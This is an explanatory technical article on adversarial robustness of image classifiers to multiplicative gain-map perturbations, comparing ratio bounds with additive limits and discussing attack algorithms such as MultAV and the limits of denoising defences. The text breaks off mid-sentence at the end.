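# Adversarial robustness of image classifiers to multiplicative perturbations, and the limits of denoising defences

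## What are multiplicative perturbations and denoising defences?

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that takes an image and returns a label such as "cat" or "stop sign". Small, carefully chosen changes to an image can make a classifier return the wrong label while a person still sees the same picture. In most research on such changes, the attacker adds a faint pattern to the image. In a multiplicative perturbation, the attacker instead multiplies each pixel by a chosen factor, usually close to one, so bright pixels change much more than dark ones. A denoising defence filters or reconstructs the image, or the network's internal features, to remove the attacker's change as if it were noise. Researchers designed most of these defences for added patterns, and it is much less clear how well they work against multiplicative perturbations.

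### Images, classifiers and gradients

A colour image of height $h$ and width $w$ is an array of $3hw$ numbers, one each for red, green and blue at every position. "Pixel" here means one of these numbers. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small photographs in ten classes, measures 32 by 32 and so has 3,072 pixels. *NAPPure* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2025), a paper on attacks that do not add a pattern, follows the usual convention that every pixel lies between 0 (black) and 1 (full brightness). Image files usually store the same values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so papers write small changes as fractions like 8/255.

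The classifier turns an image $x$ into one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. A loss function $L(\theta, x, y)$, where $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, measures how badly the scores fit the correct label $y$. The most common loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. It is about 0.01 when that probability is 99% and about 4.6 when it is 1%. Training adjusts $\theta$ to lower the loss, while an attacker keeps $\theta$ fixed and changes $x$ to raise it.

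To raise the loss, the attacker uses its gradient with respect to the image, $\nabla_x L$. The gradient has the same shape as the image, and its entry at each pixel is the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. Brightening a pixel therefore raises the loss if its entry is positive, and darkening it raises the loss if the entry is negative.

### The additive attack

An adversarial example is an input that closely resembles the original but changes the classifier's prediction. The US standards institute NIST (2025) credits Szegedy et al. and Biggio et al. with independently finding in 2013 that gradient optimisation produces such inputs.

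The standard attack is additive. It adds a pattern $d$ to an image $x$, giving $x' = x + d$, and limits the size of the pattern to $\|d\|_p \le \varepsilon$. Size is usually measured by the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which is the largest change at any single pixel, or the $\ell_2$ norm, which is the square root of the sum of all squared changes. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of defended classifiers, sets the limits on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for $\ell_\infty$ and 0.5 for $\ell_2$. Such limits are meant to ensure that no permitted change alters the true label.

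A short derivation shows why so small a pattern can do so much. For small $d$ the loss is roughly $L(x) + \sum_i g_i d_i$, where $g_i$ is the gradient at pixel $i$. Under an $\ell_\infty$ limit the best choice is $d_i = +\varepsilon$ where $g_i$ is positive and $-\varepsilon$ where it is negative, which raises the loss by $\varepsilon \sum_i |g_i|$. Each pixel contributes little, but on a CIFAR-10 image 3,072 contributions all push the same way. This one-step attack is the fast gradient sign method. The loss of a real network is not a straight line, though, so attackers get further with several smaller steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made projected gradient descent (PGD) the standard way of taking them:

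1. Start at the original image or at a random point within the permitted distance of it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every pixel by a small step $\alpha$, up or down according to the sign of its gradient.
4. Return any pixel that has strayed further than $\varepsilon$ from its original value to the nearest permitted value, and repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of rounds.

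For example, if a pixel is stored as 128, the step is 2 and the limit is 8, four upward steps bring the pixel to 136. A fifth would bring it to 138, so the projection puts it back at 136.

Mądry and colleagues also ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of five images from CIFAR-10 and MNIST (a set of handwritten digits) to test how much the starting point matters. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They took this as evidence that an attacker who relies on gradients alone will rarely do much better than PGD. The experiment covered only additive $\ell_\infty$ attacks.

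Researchers usually judge a defence by its robust accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier still gets right under a stated attack. Ideally they would measure the share it gets right under every permitted perturbation, but Croce and colleagues note that computing this exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks. An attack therefore gives only an upper bound on that share, and a better attack can lower the bound. Mądry and colleagues reported 46% for their defended CIFAR-10 network. In 2020, RobustBench's public leaderboard listed their method at 44.04% under AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks. An undefended network in the same table had 94.78% accuracy on clean images and 0.00% under attack.

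### The multiplicative attack

In a multiplicative attack, the attacker multiplies each pixel of an image $x$ by a chosen factor. These factors form an array $m$, called the gain map, and the perturbed image is $x' = x \odot m$. A factor of 1 leaves a pixel unchanged.

Multiplying a bright pixel at 0.80 and a dark pixel at 0.05 by 1.04 changes the bright one more. The bright pixel rises to 0.832, a change of about 8/255, while the dark pixel rises to 0.052, a change of about 0.5/255. A fully black pixel stays black under any factor. An additive attack that raised both pixels by 8/255 would lift the dark one to about 0.081, making it more than 60% brighter than before.

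One line of algebra connects the two kinds of attack. As Lo and Patel (2021), in *MultAV*, a multiplicative attack on video classifiers, observe, multiplying is the same as adding a pattern that depends on the image:

$$x \odot m = x + x \odot (m - 1).$$

Researchers call a multiplicative perturbation signal-dependent because its size at a pixel depends on that pixel's brightness. When Lo and Patel subtracted the original video frames from their attacked ones, this dependence was visible in the difference as an outline of the filmed object.

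Adding $d_i$ to a pixel $x_i$ that is not black is also the same as multiplying it by $1 + d_i/x_i$, so the formula alone does not separate the two attacks. They differ in what they limit. An additive attack usually bounds the difference between the attacked pixel and the original, while Lo and Patel bound the ratio of the two (the ratio bound). Nan and colleagues point out that blur and other non-additive changes can always be written as an added pattern, but that the pattern may be so large that a norm limit wide enough to allow it would also allow images of other classes.

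In earlier work, *Learning with Multiplicative Perturbations*, Yang and Ji (2019) used a mask that multiplied each pixel by 0 or 1, blacking out some pixels and leaving the rest unchanged. They optimised the mask to cover the regions that mattered most to the prediction, then trained the network to give the same answer despite the mask. They aimed to improve training. Lo and Patel note that Yang and Ji never measured the mask's strength as an attack, and that a person can easily see the mask.

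### Where multiplication arises physically

Many effects in real images are multiplicative. The light that a camera receives from a surface is roughly the light falling on it times the fraction it reflects. If a lamp dims by a tenth, every sensor reading drops by a tenth, for white paper and black ink alike, and a shadow has the same effect on part of the scene. Doubling the exposure time doubles the light that each sensor element collects, until the element saturates. Dust on the lens and small differences in sensitivity between sensor elements also scale the readings.

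Cameras usually apply a tone curve before they save a picture, and this changes the factor by which a change in light multiplies each pixel. If the curve is a power law with exponent 1/2.2, a common approximation, then doubling the light still multiplies the saved pixel, but by $2^{1/2.2} \approx 1.37$ instead of 2.

Radar and ultrasound images contain a multiplicative disturbance called speckle. Both instruments send out coherent waves, and each pixel sums the echoes from many small scatterers. The echoes reinforce each other in some pixels and cancel in others, so an evenly reflecting field or piece of tissue looks grainy. Because the grain gets stronger with the average brightness, engineers model speckle as a random gain map. Lo and Patel took the idea for their attack from speckle in ultrasound and in synthetic aperture radar, which builds detailed images from a moving antenna.

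An attacker picks the gain map that does the most damage. Dimmed lamps and speckle are not attacks, because a dimmed lamp applies nearly the same factor across large areas and speckle applies factors at random. Croce and colleagues make the same distinction in their benchmark, where they average accuracy over natural corruptions but look for the worst case under attack. A classifier can do well on nearly all random gain maps and still fail on the one an attacker chooses.

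### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including the network's architecture and parameters, and can compute gradients directly. NIST describes this as a very strong assumption that researchers make to test the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most send images to the system and read its answers. A transfer attack doesn't need even those answers. The attacker computes adversarial examples on a substitute network and sends them to the target, hoping that both networks make the same mistakes. White-box attacks can be much stronger than the other two. For example, the network of Mądry and colleagues that kept 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under white-box PGD kept 64% under black-box and transfer attacks.

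Adaptive attacks matter most for denoising defences. The attacker designs an adaptive attack with knowledge of the defence and computes it against the whole defended system. Suppose a defender blurs every image before classifying it. An attacker who runs PGD on the classifier alone learns only whether blurring disrupts a perturbation that wasn't designed to survive it. An adaptive attacker computes the gradient through both the blur and the classifier, and so finds perturbations that survive the blur. If a step in the defence has no usable gradient, the attacker can substitute an approximation of that step when computing the gradient.

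Many defences have failed against adaptive attacks. NIST cites Tramèr and colleagues, who circumvented 13 published defences this way, and Carlini and Wagner, who bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. A good score against a non-adaptive attack is therefore weak evidence that a denoising defence is robust, whichever kind of perturbation was used.

### Adversarial training and denoising

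Adversarial training means training the classifier on attacked images. Mądry and colleagues write the goal as

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{d \in S} L(\theta, x + d, y) \Big],$$

where $S$ is the set of permitted patterns. In practice the trainer runs PGD on each batch of images to approximate the inner maximum, then updates the network on the attacked images with their correct labels. The repeated attacks make training expensive, and accuracy on clean images usually falls. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared adversarially trained networks with ordinary ones of the same or a closely related architecture. On CIFAR-10 with the 8/255 limit, the adversarially trained networks were on average 7.59 percentage points less accurate on clean images. The most robust of them had 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy.

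If the loss is low for every $d$ in $S$, no permitted pattern can fool the network. This guarantee does not cover patterns outside $S$, and PGD only approximates the worst pattern inside it.

Defenders apply denoising in two places, the simpler of which is the input image. A defender can blur the image or use a filter such as non-local means, which averages pixels whose surroundings look alike. Purification is a more elaborate version that uses a generative model, a network that has learned what natural images look like. Nan and colleagues explain that an attacked image is unlikely, so the defender moves it towards images with higher likelihood under the model. Most recent purifiers use a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. One method adds enough random noise to the attacked image to mask the attacker's pattern, then uses the diffusion model to remove both.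 Another adjusts the image directly to raise its estimated likelihood.

Denoising can also be applied inside the network. A classifier computes layers of features, arrays that respond to edges, textures and larger shapes, and a small perturbation of the image can grow into a large disturbance of these features. Feature Denoising, a defence by Xie and colleagues that Lo and Patel adapted to video, inserts filtering blocks between the layers and then applies adversarial training to the whole network. Its best-performing block uses a form of non-local means. The defence's robust accuracy alone therefore does not show how much the filtering contributes beyond adversarial training.

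### Why the distinction matters

Nearly all the evidence on these defences comes from additive attacks. Akhtar, Mian and colleagues (2021), in *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision*, report that the first adversarial examples for deep image classifiers used added patterns and that the vast majority of later attacks followed that approach. Modas (2022), in *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers*, calls additive perturbations the simplest and most common kind. All 186 networks from RobustBench in Bunzel's comparison have scores against $\ell_\infty$ or $\ell_2$ attacks, but none have scores against gain maps. Nan and colleagues find that the developers of purification also evaluated it mainly on additive perturbations.

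Croce and colleagues' leaderboard also excludes classifiers that use randomness or run an optimisation loop on each input, because no standard attack evaluates them reliably. This rules out most diffusion-based purifiers, so the best-known public scores cover adversarial training far better than purification.

Croce and colleagues call robustness to small norm-bounded patterns necessary but not sufficient. Real attackers have no reason to respect such bounds. NIST describes a study of a commercial detector of phishing web pages, in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 images that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred the images without using any optimisation.

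A high robustness score against additive attacks also applies to gain maps that change the image by no more than the additive limit. It doesn't show whether the classifier can withstand stronger gain maps, and few experiments have tested this. Lo and Patel measured multiplicative attacks directly, but on video. Nan and colleagues studied still images, but their non-additive attacks were blur, occlusion and geometric distortion, none of which lets the attacker choose a separate factor for every pixel.

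## How does a limit on ratios differ from a limit on differences?

A limit on differences lets every pixel change by up to the same absolute amount, while a limit on ratios lets every pixel change by up to the same percentage of its value. The two limits therefore permit different images, and a classifier that correctly classifies every image within one limit may still misclassify an image within the other.

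### The ratio bound

For a pixel with original value $x$ and attacked value $x'$, the ratio bound is

$$\max\left(\frac{x'}{x}, \frac{x}{x'}\right) \le c.$$

Taking the larger of the two fractions treats brightening and darkening alike. With $c = 1.04$, the factor at each pixel lies between $1/1.04 \approx 0.962$ and 1.04. A black pixel has no defined ratio and counts as unchanged. Lo and Patel chose this bound for their video attack because an $\ell_\infty$ limit would cut back changes to bright pixels more than changes to dark ones.

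The attack is equivalent to adding $x \odot (m - 1)$ to the image, so the limits on the change depend on each pixel's value. Pixel $i$ can rise by at most $(c-1)x_i$ and fall by at most $(1 - 1/c)x_i$.

Some papers allow multiplicative perturbations but limit the difference between images, not the ratio. *A Little Fog for a Large Turn* (Machiraju and Balasubramanian, 2020), a paper on using synthetic fog to mislead steering systems, defines a perturbation as any transformation $\phi$ with $\|\phi(x) - x\| \le \varepsilon$ and lists multiplicative noise as one example. Under this definition with the $\ell_\infty$ norm, an additive attacker can reach every image that a multiplicative attacker can.

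Some papers limit the relative change instead. *Adversarial Ink* (Beerens and Higham, 2023) requires $|x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon x_i$, so the factor lies between $1 - \varepsilon$ and $1 + \varepsilon$. *Enhancing MR Image Segmentation with Realistic Adversarial Data Augmentation* (2021) puts the same kind of limit on a smooth gain map for medical scans. At 4%, this hardly differs from the ratio bound, since the smallest factor is 0.96 instead of 0.962. The difference matters for large changes, because a ratio bound of 2 lets the attacker at most halve a pixel's value, while a relative limit of 100% lets the attacker reduce it to zero.

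Neither kind of limit guarantees that people won't notice the change. When Beerens and Higham minimised the largest relative change on MNIST digits, their attack turned large areas of the strokes grey. It could do this because a limit on the largest relative change doesn't restrict how many pixels change by that percentage. The $\ell_\infty$ limit on differences has the same weakness.

### The log domain

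Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, $\log x' = \log x + \log m$, and the ratio bound becomes

$$|\log m_i| \le \log c \quad \text{for every pixel } i.$$

For $c = 1.04$ the right-hand side is about 0.039. In the log domain, the ratio bound is an ordinary $\ell_\infty$ limit with the same radius at every pixel. Tian, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Bias Field Poses a Threat to DNN-based X-Ray Recognition*, used this step to adapt standard additive attacks to gain maps on chest X-rays. The attacker has to convert back to ordinary pixels before running a classifier trained on them. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to $\log x_i$ is $x_i g_i$, where $g_i$ is the usual gradient at pixel $i$. For the same $g_i$, the log-domain gradient is therefore nine times as large at a pixel of 0.9 as at a pixel of 0.1.

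Without a tone curve, halving the exposure shifts the logarithms of all pixel values by the same amount, so the permitted factors stay the same, but an additive limit of 4/255 becomes twice as large relative to the image.

Lo and Patel define an $\ell_2$ version as $\|x'/x\|_2 \le \varepsilon_m + 1$, where the division is pixel by pixel, but as written this doesn't measure distance from the original image. An unchanged image has a ratio of 1 everywhere, so its norm is the square root of the number of pixel values, or about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image. A limit on $\|\log m\|_2$ would avoid the problem, because it is zero when nothing changes.

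### Which gain maps does an additive limit cover?

The table covers the case $c = 1.04$ for five pixel values between 0 and 1. The last column gives the largest ratio that an additive attack at 4/255 (about 0.0157) can produce at the same pixel. All the numbers are calculated rather than measured.

| Original pixel | Largest rise at $c = 1.04$ | Largest fall at $c = 1.04$ | Largest ratio at additive 4/255 |
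|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | no limit |
| 0.1 | 0.0040 | 0.0038 | 1.186 |
| 0.5 | 0.0200 | 0.0192 | 1.032 |
| 0.9 | 0.0360 | 0.0346 | 1.018 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.0385 | 1.016 |

Pixel values can't exceed 1, so under a ratio bound of $c = 1.04$ the largest possible change is $1 - 1/c$, or about 0.0385. A pixel at 1 can fall by this much, and a pixel at 0.9615 can rise by this much. Brighter pixels reach 1 before they can rise as far, and darker ones can't change as much because the limit is proportional to their value. In the units of most robustness papers, 0.0385 is about 9.8/255. A classifier that withstands every additive pattern up to that size also withstands every gain map within the ratio bound.

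A classifier that is robust to every additive change up to $\varepsilon$ is also robust to every change within a ratio bound of $1/(1-\varepsilon)$. This bound is about 1.016 for $\varepsilon = 4/255$ and 1.032 for $\varepsilon = 8/255$, so robustness at either of these common limits doesn't guarantee robustness at a ratio bound of 1.04.

Whether robustness to a limit on differences covers a limit on ratios also depends on the image's brightness. On the 0 to 255 scale, a 4% rise exceeds four steps only for pixels above 100, and eight steps only for pixels above 200. Robustness at 4/255 is therefore enough to cover $c = 1.04$ for a photograph with no pixel brighter than 100. It falls furthest short for bright images, such as snow scenes or scanned documents.

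A limit on differences does not guarantee any limit on ratios. An additive attack can brighten a black pixel, but no limit on ratios allows this, however loose the limit, because a black pixel has value zero and zero multiplied by any factor is still zero.

Attackers tend to change pixels by the full amount allowed. *GreedyPixel* (2025), a paper on a black-box attack, examined 1,000 adversarial examples that AutoAttack had found under an additive $\ell_\infty$ limit of $\varepsilon = 4/255$. In these examples, 70.43% of the changes were exactly $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$. This measurement covered only additive attacks, but if ratio-bounded attacks behave similarly, most factors would be close to 1.04 or 1/1.04, and many bright pixels would change by more than 4/255.

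### The effect on a linear classifier

A linear classifier shows where each attack gets its strength. It computes a score $\sum_i w_i x_i + b$ and predicts one class if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed that the fast gradient sign method finds the exact worst case here. It shifts the score by

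$$\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|.$$

On a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s in MNIST, the attack with $\varepsilon = 0.25$ raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

Under a ratio bound, an attacker who wants to raise the score multiplies pixels with positive weights by $c$ and pixels with negative weights by $1/c$. If no pixel reaches the ceiling, the shift is

$$(c-1)\sum_{w_i>0} w_i x_i + \left(1-\frac{1}{c}\right)\sum_{w_i<0} |w_i| x_i \;\approx\; (c-1)\sum_i |w_i x_i|.$$

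The additive shift depends on the weights alone, while the multiplicative shift also depends on the brightness of the corresponding pixels. For example, suppose a three-pixel image is $x = (0.1, 0.5, 0.9)$, with $\varepsilon = 4/255$ and $c = 1.04$. A classifier with weights $(3, -1, 0.5)$ relies mostly on the dark pixel. The additive attack shifts its score by 0.071 and the multiplicative attack by about 0.049. If the weights are reversed to $(0.5, -1, 3)$, the classifier relies on the bright pixel. The additive shift is still 0.071, but the multiplicative shift rises to about 0.129. If this second classifier's score were $-0.1$, only the multiplicative attack would change its prediction.

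Which attack is stronger depends on the average brightness of the image, weighted by $|w_i|$. Multiplying this average by $c - 1$ gives the additive limit that allows an equally strong attack. For $c = 1.04$ and $\varepsilon = 4/255$, the two attacks are about equally strong when the weighted average is 0.39. In the example, it is 0.28 for the first classifier and 0.72 for the second.

This matters when comparing the two kinds of attack. Lo and Patel compared multiplicative attacks at 1.04 with additive ones at 4/255, settings they chose to be similar in strength. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness of Image Shadow Removal with Shadow-adaptive Attacks* (2024) introduces an attack on shadow-removal networks whose limit at each pixel scales with brightness, because uniform changes stand out in shadows. Its theorem gives an explicit conversion, treating a brightness-dependent limit $\varepsilon_a$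 as equal in strength to a uniform limit of $\varepsilon_a$ times the image's mean brightness.

But the theorem equates only the $\ell_1$ norm of the largest possible changes (the sum of their absolute values), and either attack can do much more damage than the other when these totals are equal. The three-pixel image has a mean of 0.5, so the uniform limit that matches $\varepsilon_a = 0.04$ is 0.02. At that limit the additive attack shifts both classifiers by 0.09, while the multiplicative attack shifts one by about 0.049 and the other by about 0.129.

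For a neural network, the gradient takes the place of the weights. To a first approximation, a small gain map can raise the loss by $(c-1)\sum_i |g_i x_i|$. In *Layer-Specific Lipschitz Modulation for Fault-Tolerant Multimodal Representation Learning*, Altinses and Schwung (2026) derived a related result for a single layer with random weights. If $\epsilon_i$ is the relative change at pixel $i$, the expected squared change in the layer's output is proportional to $\sum_i x_i^2 \epsilon_i^2$. The same percentage change therefore contributes 81 times as much at a pixel of 0.9 as at a pixel of 0.1. Their proof assumes independent weights with mean zero, which fits a network at the start of training better than a trained one.

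Beerens and Higham tested how well a sum of this kind predicts vulnerability in a trained network. For each output, their condition number adds up every pixel's brightness times the absolute derivative of the output with respect to that pixel. It then divides the largest of these sums by the size of the network's output. On 1,000 MNIST images, they compared this number with the size of the perturbation that each of their two relative attacks needed. A higher number should mean a smaller perturbation is enough, but the correlations were only −0.33 and −0.34. The corresponding $\ell_2$ measure had a somewhat stronger correlation, −0.52, for an unrestricted attack. They suggest that the correlations were weaker for the relative attacks because those attacks needed larger perturbations, for which a linear approximation is less accurate.

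Their experiments also showed that locking the black pixels changes which mistakes are easiest to cause. MNIST digits are white on a black background, so multiplication can thin or fade a stroke but can't draw a new one on the background. For images of a 3, the easiest wrong label for an unrestricted attack was 5 in 57% of cases and 7 in only 4%. With the background locked, it was 5 in 48% of cases and 7 in 10%. This makes sense because turning a 3 into a 7 mostly means removing parts of its strokes. The easiest wrong label for a 9 changed from 7 to 4. This attack minimised ordinary $\ell_2$ size while keeping black pixels black, so the result is evidence about the locked background, not about the ratio bound as a whole.

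### Either attack, a choice of attacks, or both at once

A claim that a classifier resists "both kinds of attack" could describe three different threats. An evaluation might run each attack separately and report two robust accuracies. It might let the attacker choose whichever attack works on each image. Or it might let the attacker use both on the same image:

$$x' = x \odot m + d, \qquad \frac{1}{c} \le m_i \le c, \qquad \|d\|_\infty \le \varepsilon.$$

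Separate scores for two attacks don't determine how well a classifier would withstand an attacker who can choose between them for each image. Suppose a classifier withstands the additive attack on 60 of 100 images and the multiplicative attack on 55. It could withstand both on as many as 55 images, if every image it fails on under the additive attack is also one it fails on under the multiplicative attack, or on as few as 15, if it fails on no image under both. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, consider accuracy against an attacker who can choose a more natural measure for security than average accuracy across attacks.

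They also studied an attacker who mixes two attacks under one shared budget, for example by using half of each limit. For linear classifiers and $\ell_p$ limits, they proved that mixing is no more effective than choosing the stronger of the two attacks. A half-and-half mixture produces the average of the two full shifts, which can't exceed the larger one. The same argument works for a ratio bound if the attacker applies the split to the equivalent added pattern $x \odot (m-1)$. In the three-pixel example, the half-and-half mixture shifts the first classifier by 0.060 and the second by 0.100, less than the stronger single attack in each case.

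An attacker who can use both limits in full is more dangerous because the shifts add up, moving the first classifier's score by about 0.120 and the second's by about 0.200. A black pixel can move again, and a white one can fall by as much as 13.8/255. Additive robustness alone could guarantee safety against both attacks at once only if it covered all additive changes of that size.

Neural networks are not linear, so a mixture could be worse for them than either attack alone. Tramèr and Boneh found no sign of this for mixtures of $\ell_p$ attacks on CIFAR-10 networks. But they proved for a simple linear model, and found in experiments, that mixing $\ell_\infty$ noise with small rotations and shifts makes a stronger attack than either alone. They did not test gain maps. A small gain map resembles an $\ell_\infty$ attack with a different limit at each pixel, so mixtures that include one probably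 behave more like mixtures of $\ell_p$ attacks.

The order of operations matters slightly. If the attacker adds $d$ first and then multiplies, the factor also scales $d$, so an added 4/255 can grow to 4.16/255. Anyone evaluating the combined attack therefore has to state which operation comes first.

### Rounding, black level and gamma

The arithmetic so far treats pixels as exact numbers on a scale where zero means no light. Image files store pixels as whole numbers, and a zero in a file may not mean no light.

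Rounding mainly affects dark pixels. On the 0 to 255 scale, a 4% change to a pixel below 25 is smaller than one step, so the pixel can't change if the stored image must satisfy the ratio bound exactly. Under that requirement, no pixel can change by more than nine steps. If the attacker applies the bound before rounding, a pixel of 13 can become 13.52 and round to 14, which is a ratio of 1.077. Papers should therefore state whether the bound applies before or after rounding. An additive limit of 4/255 avoids this problem because it is exactly four steps.

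Rounding can also undo an attack. *Walking on the Edge* (2019) reports that it can push an image near the border between two classes back into its true class. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) repairs the attack after rounding by changing one pixel value at a time until it works as well as before. Both findings concern additive attacks. Under a tight ratio bound, the repair would have fewer changes to choose from, because many dark pixels have no other permitted value.

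Under a ratio limit, the black level determines which pixels the attacker can change. If someone inverted the MNIST images to show black ink on white paper, the attacker could change the background but not the ink. An additive limit would permit the same changes either way. A small offset also affects how much the attacker can change a pixel. If a camera adds 0.05 to every reading, a true signal of 0.01 is stored as 0.06, and a 4% change to the stored value is 0.0024, or 24% of the true signal.

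Many classifiers also standardise their input by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. For an additive attack, this only rescales the limit. *When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks* (2026), a paper on classifying financial images, converts limits defined on the original pixels in this way. A ratio limit has no similar conversion, because subtracting the mean moves the zero point. With a mean of 0.5, multiplying the standardised values by 1.04 lowers a pixel of 0.1 by 0.016, raises a pixel of 0.9 by the same amount, and leaves a pixel of 0.5 unchanged, which changes the contrast instead of the brightness. An attacker who wants a true gain map has to apply the factors before standardisation.

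Gamma encoding, the power-law tone curve cameras use, multiplies the logarithm of each pixel's value by the exponent $\gamma$, so a ratio bound of $c$ becomes $c^\gamma$ at every pixel. With an exponent of 1/2.2, a 4% change in light changes the saved value by about 1.8%, and a 4% change in the saved value corresponds to a change of about 9% in light. sRGB, the standard encoding for web images, only approximates a power law. It is a straight line near black, so a 4% change in light there remains 4% in the saved value. The same change in light becomes about 2.6% for a saved value near 0.1 and 1.8% for one near 0.74.

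Changing the exponent is also a possible attack, and *Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing over Multiplicative Parameters of Input Transformations* (2021) studies it. "Multiplicative" here refers to the exponents, which multiply when someone applies two gamma corrections in a row, unless a file format rounds the result. A gamma correction is also a gain map, since $x^\gamma = x \cdot x^{\gamma-1}$, but its factors are furthest from 1 in the dark areas. An exponent of 1.1 changes a pixel of 0.9 by a ratio of 1.011 and a pixel of 0.1 by a ratio of 1.26. A modest gamma change can therefore exceed a ratio bound of 1.04 while altering bright pixels very little.

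Gamma can also distort comparisons between datasets. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) reports that changing gamma barely affected clean accuracy, but could drastically change robust accuracy under the same adversarial training. A fixed additive limit may be part of the reason, because the same difference corresponds to a different ratio once the pixels are brighter or darker. A ratio bound would avoid that unevenness, but its value would still depend on the encoding. A bound of 1.04 therefore has a definite physical meaning only if a paper states whether it applies to light or to saved pixels.

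## How are multiplicative attacks computed, and how strong are they?

Attackers compute multiplicative perturbations with the same gradient methods as additive ones, but they update factors instead of added amounts. Undefended networks have little resistance to these attacks. Changes of at most 4% per pixel can make one video classifier misclassify more than 90% of clips. A single gain map applied to every image can also fool a classifier, and so can smooth changes like those caused by a lamp or a camera setting. But several attacks that researchers describe in terms of exposure, lightness or speckle don't multiply each pixel by a chosen factor.

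### A separate factor for every pixel

MultAV, the video attack by Lo and Patel, is PGD with multiplication in place of addition:

1. Start from the original video.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current video.
3. Multiply each pixel by a step factor $\alpha_m$ if its gradient is positive, and divide it by $\alpha_m$ if its gradient is negative.
4. Return any pixel whose ratio to its original value has left the range from $1/c$ to $c$ to the nearer end of that range, and repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of rounds.

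In symbols, one round is

$$x^{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{c}\left(x^t \odot \alpha_m^{\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)}\right),$$

where $\mathrm{Clip}_c$ enforces the ratio bound. Lo and Patel used a step of 1.01, a bound of 1.04 and five rounds. A pixel of 0.50 whose gradient stays positive rises to 0.505, 0.510 and 0.515. The fourth step would take it to 0.5203, so the clipping sets it to 0.52. A pixel ends at the bound only if its gradient has the same sign in all five rounds, so a longer attack might do more damage.

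MultAV is the same as running PGD on the logarithm of the video, where the ratio bound is an ordinary $\ell_\infty$ limit. Existing PGD code can therefore run the attack if an exponential is placed in front of the classifier. Black pixels need separate treatment because zero has no logarithm. The code must also stop bright pixels from rising above 1, a step the published formula leaves out. At every pixel above zero, the log-domain gradient has the same sign as the usual one, so MultAV and ordinary PGD move the pixel in the same direction.

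Lo and Patel tested MultAV on UCF101, a set of 13,320 video clips of 101 kinds of human action. Their classifier was a 3D ResNet-18, a network whose filters extend over time as well as across each frame. Its accuracy fell from 76.90% on clean clips to 7.19% under attack. Random guessing would score about 1%. Networks with adversarial training did much better against the same attack.

This result doesn't show whether multiplication is more damaging than addition, because Lo and Patel report no additive attack on the undefended network. It may also overstate the danger for still images. A clip of 16 colour frames at 112 by 112, a common input size for video networks, has about 602,000 pixel values, four times as many as a 224 by 224 colour photograph. If changing each value adds a little to the loss, an attacker with the same 4% limit can increase the loss more on a video than on a photograph.

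### MultAV with other limits

Lo and Patel also describe an $\ell_2$ version, which changes pixels with large gradients more than pixels with small ones. It multiplies pixel $i$ by $\alpha_m$ raised to the power $g_i/\|g\|_2$, with $\alpha_m = 3.55$. This version lowered accuracy to 2.67%, but it is unclear how large a perturbation produced that figure.

The published setting of $\varepsilon_m = 160$ limits the norm of the ratios $x'/x$ to 161. For an unchanged video, every ratio is 1 and the norm is the square root of the number of values, so the limit excludes any original video with more than $161^2 = 25{,}921$ values. A single 112 by 112 colour frame has 37,632. The unchanged 16-frame clip has a norm of about 776, and an attacker would have to cut typical pixels to about a fifth of their brightness to bring it down to 161. The experiment presumably used a different limit.

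If 160 was instead meant to limit the distance from the original in the log domain, it had no effect. Each round changes the log video by an $\ell_2$ distance of $\log 3.55 \approx 1.27$, so five rounds can change it by at most 6.3. The additive $\ell_2$ attack that Lo and Patel paired with this one has the same problem, because five steps of length 1 add up to at most 5, also far below 160. The step size and the number of rounds would then determine the strength of both attacks.

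The $\ell_2$ version could probably be stronger, too. In the log domain the steepest direction is $x \odot g$, but the published update uses $g$ and so gives bright pixels no extra weight.

The remaining three versions change only part of each frame, by factors that a viewer could easily notice:

- One multiplies the pixels in a 30 by 30 rectangle and lowered accuracy to 2.30%.
- One multiplies a border 10 pixels wide, with a ratio bound of 3.55, and lowered accuracy to 0.26%.
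- One multiplies 100 separate pixels per frame, also with a bound of 3.55, and lowered accuracy to 4.02%.

For the rectangle, the paper gives a ratio bound of 1.7 and a step factor of 3.55, so any single step exceeds the bound. For the other two attacks, the numbers are the other way round, which suggests a misprint.

### One transformation for all images

MultAV needs a new gain map for every video. A universal attack uses a single perturbation for every input, so the attacker can prepare it in advance and doesn't need gradients at the time of the attack. Zamichos, Mygdalis and Pitas, in *Properties of Learning Multiplicative Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Data*, propose a universal attack called MUAT. They write the image as a column of $D$ numbers and multiply it by a learned matrix:

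$$x' = Tx.$$

In one version, $T$ is a full matrix, so each new pixel is a weighted sum of all the original pixels. For a 28 by 28 MNIST digit, this takes $784^2 = 614{,}656$ weights. In the other version, $T$ is diagonal, so each pixel is multiplied by its own weight, and the same digit needs only 784 weights.

Only the diagonal version is a gain map. A full matrix can blur an image or shift it sideways. Unlike a gain map, it can also brighten a black pixel by mixing in light from a white one.

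Training starts from the identity matrix, which changes nothing, and then minimises

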